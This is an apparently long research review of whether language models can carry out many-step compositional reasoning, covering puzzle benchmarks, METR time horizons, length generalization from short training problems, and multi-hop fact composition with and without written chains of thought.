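The most widely discussed claim that reasoning models fail on problems with many steps comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested models on four puzzles whose size could be adjusted. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with a rival's agent.

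"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest. Close to that point, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were mostly well below their output limits. Adding a solution algorithm to the prompt made little difference.

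Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus, objected to several parts of the design:

- River crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models' answers counted as failures.
- A full list of moves for 13 disks wouldn't fit into 64,000 tokens, and models sometimes stop early to keep the list short.
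- Several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks.
- The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require a search.

The first objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version. Dropping them changes little, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The argument about output length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, yet the models began to collapse at around that number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50, which is too early to be explained by models stopping before the end.

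The programs show that the models knew the method, though perhaps only because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Lawsen also ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Sinha and colleagues likewise interpret the Apple results as a failure to carry out a known method, arguing that the models followed a correct plan for many moves before making a mistake.

However, the results don't quite fit a model making independent mistakes at a constant rate. If a model made a mistake on 2% of its moves, its first mistake would come around move 50 on average, and it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 53% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time. Moves seem to become harder when there are more disks to keep track of, or when the puzzle is larger than the examples a model has seen.

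That an algorithm in the prompt doesn't help is less surprising than it sounds. The models probably already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, and the one for the checkers puzzle was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to explore the dead ends.

Shojaee and colleagues' own data support Lawsen's last point. Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, but the models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi problems that took about 100 moves while failing river crossings that took about ten. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web. If so, part of what looks like a failure to handle long chains is unfamiliarity with the puzzle, and the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty when comparing different kinds of problem.

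### Long tasks since 2025

A model can sometimes avoid working through a long chain of steps by writing code. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) tried to make an existing set of logic questions harder. The questions asked whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. Adding many more clauses had no effect on the reference model, a version of Google's Gemini, because it wrote a line of Python that evaluated the whole expression. Length therefore stops being an obstacle when a model can run code and the problem is easy to express as a program, but this isn't evidence that the model could follow a long chain in writing.

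Kazemi and colleagues then replaced some of the clauses with statements, such as one about the capital of Canada, so that the code no longer worked on its own. On this version, GPT-4o was right 22.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was right 67% of the time. On long calculations with newly invented operators, GPT-4o scored 5.5% and o3-mini 73%. On questions that combine reasoning with detailed knowledge of sports, GPT-4o scored 25% and o3-mini 26.5%. The two models differ in more than their reasoning training, but these results match Zhou and colleagues' finding that such training improves reasoning much more than knowledge.

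Models can also complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to task length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Their update of METR's results added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on the original tasks doubled every four months, and some abilities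 are still improving exponentially. If the work consisted of equal steps and the simple formula held, the error rate per step would have to fall by about half with each doubling.

Current models can't be as limited as GPT-3 was in 2023. But the time a task takes doesn't measure its compositional depth. Someone might need a whole day to fix the same small fault in 300 files, though the depth is only a few steps, while a chess player may work through a line of 15 dependent moves in two minutes. Human time also includes reading, typing and looking things up, so knowledge difficulty can make a task longer too. And an agent that runs its code and sees an error message can repair the mistake, which raises c in the recovery formula, so it doesn't have to get every step right the first time to complete a task that takes a person all day.

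The time a task takes people isn't an even measure of its difficulty for models either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

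The human times are also uncertain. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon were 10 hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The horizons' growth rate is more reliable, as it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

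The long horizons apply to work that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

For a supervisor who can label only short problems, the main gap in this evidence is that we don't know how long the training tasks were. Dziri and colleagues knew which problem sizes GPT-3 had been trained on, but a model that completes a long task in 2026 may have generalized from much shorter ones or been trained on tasks nearly as long.

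## When does training on short problems carry over to longer ones?

In experiments on small artificial tasks, researchers generate every problem themselves, so they know how long the training problems are. These experiments show that training on short problems can prepare a model for much longer ones, but only under fairly specific conditions.

### Early failures

Before transformers became standard, *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump left", for example, becomes a left turn followed by a jump. Lake and Baroni trained networks on every command that takes up to 22 actions and tested them on the rest, which take 24 to 48. The test commands used only familiar words, but the best network got 20.8% of them right. When they instead held out a random fifth of the commands,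 so that training and test commands had similar lengths, the best network got 99.8% right.

Part of the difficulty was stopping at the right point. When the researchers gave the best network the number of actions to produce, its accuracy on the long commands rose to 60.2%. Even then, accuracy fell from about 96% on commands requiring 24 actions to 23% on those requiring 48.

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, ran similar tests on LaMDA, a family of Google language models. One task, parity, is to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Another is to find the final value of a variable in a short program. Models fine-tuned on strings of 10 to 21 bits did well on those lengths and poorly on longer ones. Size made little difference across a range from 244 million to 64 billion parameters.

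Fine-tuning on written steps failed too. When the string was longer than any in training, the model made mistakes even in its first few steps, although it had been trained on such early steps many times. But putting a few short worked examples in the prompt of a 128-billion-parameter model, without any fine-tuning, helped. For this test, Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about people who either flip a coin or leave it alone. The model could then track the coin through 20 people with reasonable accuracy.

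The examples probably worked by drawing out a skill the model already had. Including worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning made no clear difference on the programs, which the model handled poorly to begin with. Anil and colleagues suggest that in such cases fine-tuning has to teach a new skill, and that the model learns it in a way that works only for short problems.

The programs also allowed a rare comparison between length and compositional depth, meaning the length of the longest chain of dependent variables. Fine-tuned models did well on programs with more lines than any in training, as long as the programs were no deeper than those in training.

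### When one short program solves every length

Some tasks do carry over to longer problems, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which. They use a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a text. Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalize to longer problems if three conditions hold:

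- A single transformer could solve the task at every length.
- The solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L.
- The training data are so varied that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer problems.

Copying a string in which every symbol is different meets these conditions. Suppose the string is "a c d b" and the model has written "a c" so far. It finds the c in the original string and copies the next symbol, d. This rule works for a string of any length, and models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. The rule does not work if the string contains only a's and b's, because one a may come before a b and another before an a. The model then has to keep track of its exact position, and models failed on longer strings of this kind.

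Training on short problems also fails to carry over to longer ones in ordinary addition. To add 54 and 37, a model has to write the 9 of 91 first, but that digit depends on the carry from 4 + 7. In 381 + 619, the carry passes through all three columns before the leading 1 of 1,000 is certain. The model also has to work out which digits belong in the same column, and their positions change with the length of the numbers. On problems five or more tokens longer than those in training, the models did no better than chance.

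Zhou and colleagues then changed the format in two ways. They put a letter in front of each digit to mark its column, and they had the model write the last digit of the answer first:

```
ordinary:      5 4 + 3 7 > 9 1
reformatted:   a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7 > b 1 a 9
```

The model now starts with column b, where 4 + 7 makes 11, and writes 1. For column a, it uses the letter to find the 5 and the 3. It can tell from column b that it must carry a 1, so it writes 9. Longer sums repeat this step. Once the training problems went up to a little over 40 digits, most models could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carry ran through every column.

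When columns were labelled with letters but digits were in their usual order, models could do longer sums only if the carries were short. They could also do longer sums with long carries when Zhou and colleagues included many long carries in the training data, which fits their third condition. Randomly chosen numbers rarely produce long carries, so a model can do well on them with a shortcut that looks at only a few columns.

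The conjecture summarizes experiments and has not been proven. Zhou and colleagues classed a task as hard when they couldn't write a simple program for it, but someone else might find one. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, also doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn. They expect that a large transformer starts out with a chaotic mixture of many computations and may not find the short one from there.

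### Finding the right part of the text

Transformers usually get the order of tokens from a position encoding, a signal marking each token's position. If a network learns a separate signal for each position and trains only on texts of 40 tokens, it learns nothing about position 41. Convolutional networks, another type that learns such signals, scored almost 0% on SCAN's long commands, and *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) explains the score this way.

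Zhou and colleagues got around the problem by shifting short training examples to random places in a longer text, so that the model was trained on every position. Another solution, position coupling, gives the same position number to tokens that belong together, such as digits in the same column. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that models solving parity with written steps generalized much worse with more standard position encodings than with a version of position coupling.

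Better position encodings only partly solve the problem. Anil and colleagues padded their parity problems so that each written step was always the same distance from the bit it needed. This helped, but the models still did poorly on longer strings. The researchers concluded that the main cause was distractors, parts of the text irrelevant to the current step.

Xiao and Liu (2023) prove in *Conditions for Length Generalization in Learning Reasoning Skills* that training on short problems can be enough for solving problems of any length if three conditions hold. The solver must work through the problem one written step at a time, each step must have a finite number of possible inputs, and the parts of the text that a step needs must never be more than a fixed distance R apart. In 2 + 3 × 4, the next step is 3 × 4, and the 3 and the 4 are two places apart, so R is 2 for expressions of this kind,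 however long they are. Allowing brackets, as in 2 + (3 × 4), raises R to 4.

Addition written on one line has no such limit. The last digits of two n-digit numbers are n + 1 places apart, so the distance is 3 for 54 + 37 and 51 for two 50-digit numbers. But addition easily meets the condition on inputs, because each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations. Short sums can cover all of these, and they need to, because a model could fit every example it has seen and still get an unseen combination wrong.

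These conditions are sufficient, but a fixed distance doesn't seem to be necessary. In Zhou and colleagues' reformatted sums, the two digits of a column also get further apart as the numbers grow, but the letters make them easy to find. It may be enough that the model can find what it needs by the same rule at every length.

### Repeating the same layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can do more computation on a harder problem by writing out intermediate steps. A network can also run the same layers repeatedly, which allows more latent reasoning without extra parameters.

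Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tried this on mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums. For a prefix sum, the network has to output, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They trained networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on strings of up to 48 bits, using more repetitions for the longer strings. Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) then worked on what they called overthinking, where too many repetitions make the answer worse. Their remedy included feeding the original problem back in at every repetition. Networks trained this way on 32-bit strings could solve prefix sums of 512 bits.

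Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, connected this approach with RASP-L. Parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols have no known RASP-L program, but a short program can solve them if it runs repeatedly. Transformers that repeated their layers generalized better than the alternatives on such tasks. But training required knowing how many repetitions each problem needed, which is easy to work out for parity but not for most questions.

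Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, did not use this information. Their networks learned 2,000 made-up facts about 200 entities and had to follow chains of them without writing anything down. With real facts, naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" would be a two-fact chain. After training on chains of up to 12 facts, the best networks could follow chains of 19, and another network trained on chains of up to 16 could follow chains of 24. The networks needed more repetitions than in training to follow these longer chains. Too many repetitions again caused overthinking, and feeding the problem back in didn't prevent it here.

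One network took far longer to find the general rule than to extend it to longer chains. It needed more than 1.3 million training updates to learn chains of up to four facts, but only about 8,000 or fewer for each additional fact, up to chains of 22.

Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested repeated layers on three tasks with yes/no or true/false answers, where guessing gives about 50%:

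| Task | Depth in training | Accuracy on deeper problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a path between two points in a network? | 1–5 links | 100% up to 8 links, chance at 10 |
| Is a nested logical expression true? | 1–8 levels | Over 90% at 14 levels |
| Does a family relation follow from a text? | 2–5 relations | At least 66% at 6 and 7, near chance at 9 |

The repeated layers clearly beat an ordinary transformer only on the path task. For that task, Chen had built in part of the solution by letting information travel just one link per repetition. On the logical expressions, the repeated layers averaged 95% on deeper problems, while an ordinary transformer with 6.4 times as many parameters averaged 97%.

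More feedback during training made the path network worse. A wider version solved 84% of the problems with 10 links when Chen scored only its final answer, but accuracy fell to chance when Chen also scored the answer after every repetition. Networks trained with the extra scoring got 65–69% of 12-link problems right after a single repetition, before the necessary information could have arrived, so they must have been using shortcuts such as the number of links in the network. This result doesn't count against checking written steps, because Chen's feedback rewarded early guesses at the final answer, whereas a supervisor who checks a written step judges only whether that step is right.

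### Letting the model label slightly longer problems

If a model can solve problems slightly longer than those in its training data, it may be able to label them itself. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first train a model on correctly labelled short problems. They then have it answer problems that are, for example, one digit longer, add those answers to the training data and train it again. They repeat this with slightly longer problems each round.

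Most of the experiments used a transformer with only 14 million parameters, no pretraining and no position encodings:

| Task | Correctly labelled problems | Length reached | Filter on the model's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, last digit first | Up to 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | Up to 10 symbols | Over 120 symbols | None |
| Ordinary addition | Up to 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
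| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Length and agreement |
| Path through a maze | Up to 9 moves | 30 moves | Agreement |

Accuracy was close to perfect at the lengths shown for addition, copying and multiplication. Relative to the training problems, these extensions are all larger than those reported by Chen and by Kohli and colleagues, but smaller than the 16-fold jump from 32 to 512 bits on prefix sums. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

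A model can train on its own mistakes, make more of them at the next length, and then train on those too. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. After seven rounds without any filter, the multiplication model solved only 13.7% of six-digit by six-digit problems.

Two filters stopped the avalanche, and neither required knowing the correct answers. The first discards answers that are much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, because wrong answers often leave out digits or whole steps. For the second, Lee and colleagues train several models from different random starting points and keep only answers that most or all of them give. Five models averaged 31% accuracy on multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, but when at least four of them gave the same answer, it was right 93.3% of the time.

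Agreement between separately trained models is informative because they tend to make different mistakes. It can't remove a mistake they all share, and they could share one if the short training problems lead them all to the same shortcut.

Some wrong labels always get through. Models memorized these and became less accurate on those problems, but they could still learn the general rule if most labels were right. The kinds of errors models make themselves, such as a missing digit or a digit off by one, did more damage than random answers. Models also tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

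On the mazes, checking that every move followed an open passage worked much better than checking that the path ended in the right place. Agreement between models worked about as well as doing both checks. A supervisor who can check single moves but can't find the whole path could therefore provide a useful filter, though agreement between models might make the supervisor unnecessary.

The method needs a supply of longer problems, sorted by difficulty, and a model that can already solve problems slightly longer than those it has seen. Lee and colleagues expect too little of this generalization for the method to work on multiplication without written steps. They also found a faster schedule that made problems longer by several digits at a time, but for addition and copying they chose the step size by measuring accuracy against correct answers, which a supervisor who can label only short problems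 couldn't do.

### When written steps make things worse

Written steps can help or hurt even on simple tasks. Zhou and colleagues got models to solve longer parity problems by having them write down, at each 1, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. But writing out steps made the models less accurate at finding the most common symbol in a string, because the steps were harder to produce than the answer itself.

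Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, studied this on a much larger scale, with 23 million true or false statements of formal logic. They fine-tuned some models to write a proof before answering and others to answer directly. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones. They describe each group of statements by its depth, the number of steps a proof takes including dead ends, and its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size. In the title, a boule (a round loaf) stands for broad, shallow tasks and a baguette for narrow, deep ones.

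Writing a proof usually helped on the two broad groups and hurt on the two narrow ones. It hurt most on statements about fitting pigeons into holes, which needed the longest proofs. On those statements, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered directly.

This is surprising, since written steps should matter most when the chain of reasoning is long. The models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong true-or-false judgements, but on deep problems they often didn't finish the proof. Direct answers may also have benefited because the groups were narrow. If all the statements look similar, some feature of the statement may reveal the answer without a proof.

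A simpler task showed the same trade-off. A small transformer had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along one of several chains. With more chains, a model that answered directly got worse at longer distances, while a model that first listed a whole chain stayed accurate. But when the chains doubled in length, the model that listed them needed about four times the width to learn the training problems, compared with twice the width for the model that answered directly.

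Tong and colleagues trained the models to imitate fixed proofs, so their results may not apply to models that develop their own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. The models also sometimes reached a correct verdict without giving a valid proof.

Stopping at the right point was also a major problem in another recent experiment. In *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave models a rule, usually as a short program, and trained them to carry it out in writing. Many errors on longer problems occurred because the models repeated a loop too few times or never left it.

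Practice on other tasks reduced these errors. Hu and colleagues first trained models on 76 tasks with problems of length 1 to 15, then on new tasks with problems of length 1 to 5. On the new tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model was almost as accurate at length 30 as on the short problems, while a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy declined slowly with length. The skill of keeping count of steps therefore seems to carry over between tasks. A supervisor who can't label long problems of one kind could train the model on long problems of another kind that a program can label.

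### What a supervisor can do with short problems

Whether training carries over to longer problems depends a lot on the choice of short ones. Zhou and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another. Models trained on sequences of every length up to 60 could produce sequences of length 150 almost perfectly, but models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all. A supervisor should therefore vary the length of the problems, include rare kinds of steps (such as long carries), and write solutions in which the information for the next step is easy to find.

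Checking whether this has worked is harder. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity problems with different learning rates and batch sizes. The models did almost equally well on short strings but very differently on longer ones, so a supervisor couldn't have used a test on short strings to pick the model that did best on longer ones. Agreement between several models on longer problems would be a better sign, though they might all have learned the same shortcut.

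The tasks in these experiments are also unusually regular. Adding a hundred columns of digits repeats the same step as adding two, and a program can generate as many hundred-digit sums as needed. In research mathematics, the next step may need an idea that appears in no shorter proof, and nobody can sort unsolved problems by how many steps their solutions take. The successes with addition and mazes show that weak supervision can work on long chains of reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence about chains in which each step is different.

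## Can a model know every fact and still fail to combine them?

A chain of facts needs a different piece of knowledge at each step, unlike a long sum. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Yoko Ono was his wife. Researchers call each lookup a hop. A model can correctly answer a separate question about each fact and still get the combined question wrong.

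Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers all the underlying single-fact questions correctly. If a model knows both facts needed for 80 combined questions but gets 32 of them wrong, its gap is 40%.

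This number reflects both failures to combine facts and unreliable recall of them. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of recalling a fact each time a question requires it. It may get both single questions right, but its chance of recalling both facts again for the combined question is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Even if it combines facts perfectly, its measured gap will be 19%.

The measured gap can also be too small. Many web pages mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model can learn to connect the two directly without using the fact about Lennon. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. Without a chain of thought, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the linking item was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was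 a year.

### Facts taught one at a time

To rule out stored answers altogether, researchers can teach a model facts that nobody has ever combined. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, did this with made-up people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question combining the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both with and without a chain of thought. They then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243 pairs.

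The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write down the linking name first. Without a chain of thought, all four did no better than chance. Llama and Qwen gave the right city no higher a probability than a city picked at random from the other answers.

The order in which a network stores facts may be one cause of the failure, but it doesn't seem to be the only one. A transformer goes through its layers once per token, so if it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it finds Hay too late to look up the city. If this were the only problem, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to store the first fact of each pair in its lower layers and the second in its higher layers, but this didn't help. Training the network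 to represent the linking name halfway through its layers didn't help either, because it didn't learn to do so for new names.

Latent reasoning did work under some other conditions:

| How the model got the two facts | Accuracy without a chain of thought |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both in the prompt, among unrelated facts | Above chance |
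| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | About 20% |

In the last of these experiments, Llama learned, for instance, that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. It was then asked for the creator of her favourite language, which requires a real fact. Llama could recall more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, so its accuracy would have been about 65% if it had combined them perfectly. Its actual accuracy was less than a third of that. Still, no web page connects a fictional person with Scala's creator, so the correct answers are very strong evidence that models can combine facts without writing anything down.

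Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one real fact made so much difference and left the explanation open. Perhaps a model needs practice using a particular fact as the second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models combined facts reliably when the second step was of a kind that had appeared in training, and otherwise failed even though they knew both facts. Pretraining data probably includes many sentences that lead to Scala's creator through an indirect description of the language, but no sentence leads to Hay's birthplace in this way.

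Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested the role of practice directly in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 made-up people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about a single fact, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when somebody's friend was born. Models with 124 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

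Next, they added statements that combined two facts to the pretraining data, but only for some of the people. The best of nine mixtures of formats raised accuracy on two-fact questions about these people to 76%. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1–2% with every mixture. The models may have recalled some of the correct answers from pretraining, which included combined statements about the same people. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. Accuracy on three-fact questions stayed at 1–2% for both groups.

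If large models learned in the same way, a supervisor couldn't teach them to combine obscure facts by having them practise on famous ones. Longer chains would be harder still. Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two to four facts in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). The number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain, and the training data it needed grew exponentially. Kohli and colleagues' repeated-layer networks are a partial exception, since they could follow somewhat longer chains than they had trained on.

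### Checking the facts before the combination

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, separate shaky knowledge from a failure to combine by counting a question only if the model passes two checks:

1. It gives the right answer about each fact in every one of several wordings.
2. It answers each part of the combined question correctly on its own.

Residual composition failure is the share of the remaining questions that the model still gets wrong.

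Their benchmark has 390 questions about the dates of 79 historical facts. The simplest ask which of two events, more than 50 years apart, came first. The others involve 4 to 11 events. Models have to sort them, say which happened after a given event, or pick the one that falls within a given period. The models could write one to four sentences before answering, so the test doesn't measure purely latent reasoning.

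The check on wordings removed 15–44% of the questions that would have counted if one correct answer to each part had been enough. But it lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Unreliable knowledge therefore explains some, but not most, of the compositionality gap in these models.

Three models with almost equally stable knowledge gave very different results on the two-event questions:

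| Model | Training after pretraining | Stable facts | Residual failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Rewards for checked answers | 87.7% | 0% of 17 questions |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human feedback | 89.9% | 12% of 25 |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 47% of 19 |

The 47% is nine wrong answers, and with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 71%. In a larger test with 360 questions that combined only a few facts, DeepHermes failed 16.4%, Qwen2.5 10.8% and Qwen3 none. The order of the models is the same, but the gap is much smaller. DeepHermes also did about as well on the two-event questions as it would have by guessing. A model that knows both dates should do better than that on events 50 years apart, so DeepHermes may have had trouble with something else, such as the answer format. When Yu and colleagues re-examined 251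 failures from two related tests, they attributed 28% to formatting or scoring.

Models failed much more often on questions with more events. Qwen2.5's failure rate rose from 12% with two events to 70% with four, 79% with six and 81% with eight. (The four-, six- and eight-event groups also include some slightly larger questions.) All four models that passed the checks often enough to be compared failed at least 67% of the six-event questions.

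Yu and colleagues call the number of facts "depth", but it isn't compositional depth. A model sorting eight events can look up all eight dates at once, so extra events mostly add parallel work. They also make guessing harder, since two events have two possible orders and four have 24. The type of question mattered as much as the number of events. With four events, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of the questions about what happened after a given event and 92.9% of the sorting questions.

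To find out whether retrieval was the problem, Yu and colleagues also put the necessary facts in the prompt. They gave 165 questions about invented families, places and numbers to Qwen2.5, which passed the check on the parts for 36 of them. They report that it failed the combined question in 88.9% of these cases and infer that it had trouble combining facts rather than finding them. The 88.9% figure is hard to trust because the breakdown by type of question adds up to only 28 failures, which would be 78%, and lists 11 failures in a group of 33 questions on which the model supposedly scored 97%.

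The other failure rates are probably also too high. A language model graded the answers, and in a sample with many doubtful cases, it accepted only 57% of the answers that a human annotator considered right. Results also depended on the prompt. When Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 the same 122 questions in three formats, it gave the same answer in all three for only 24 of them.

### Practice with fewer facts

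Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 on the combined questions, using reinforcement learning from checked answers. Its knowledge of the single facts barely changed, but its residual failure fell:

| Questions in training | 4 events | 6 events | 8 events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 events | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 events, with more training | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
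| 2, 4, 6 and 8 events, with more training | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training on questions with two and four events lowered the failure rate by about 20 points on six-event questions and 7 points on eight-event questions. Compared with no training, the failure rate on eight-event questions fell by 45 points when the training data included eight-event questions and by 9 points when it didn't. The supervision gap recovered is therefore about 20%, far below the 72–97% that Hase and colleagues found with solved examples in the prompt.

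That 20% may be too pessimistic, because Yu and colleagues may have trained and tested on the same questions. The training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has for those numbers of events. If the questions were the same, the model could have memorized some answers, inflating the 45-point gain. The gains of 20 and 7 points are more trustworthy because they come from questions with numbers of events the model hadn't trained on, though all the questions draw on the same 79 facts. The eight-event results also rest on only about 37 questions.

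A chain of thought helped without any further training. When Qwen3 could write thousands of words before answering, its residual failure was 29% with four events, 19% with six and 23% with eight, and no longer rose with the number of events. Yu and colleagues describe the reduction as three- to fivefold, but by their own figures it was between twofold and fourfold. With Qwen2.5, an instruction to think step by step cut failures by less than half. The effect again varied by type of question. Qwen3's failure rate fell to 4% on sorting but was still 53% on questions about what happened after a given event.

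This suggests that the models failed mostly because they couldn't write out intermediate steps, and that even a weak supervisor could get a model to combine facts correctly much more often just by letting it do so. However, all of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and questions about dates.

### Recalling several facts at once in frontier models

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested much stronger models on chains of well-known facts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the chains right when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge can't explain many of its failures.

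| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini had lost the same proportion of its correct answers with each extra hop, it would still have got about 19% right, so its accuracy fell faster than it would have with a constant error rate per hop.

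For the Opus 4 and Gemini results, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The numbers are the same for every question, so they can't record an intermediate result the way a written step does, but they give the network more places to compute before it has to answer. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if it came with any reasoning, and he estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the results.

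The same experiments show that whether one lookup has to wait for another matters more than the number of lookups. When Gemini had to add two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, it was right 89% of the time, and it can look up both facts at the same time. When it had to take one more step and name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right 36% of the time, because it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. This comparison tests compositional depth better than sorting events does.

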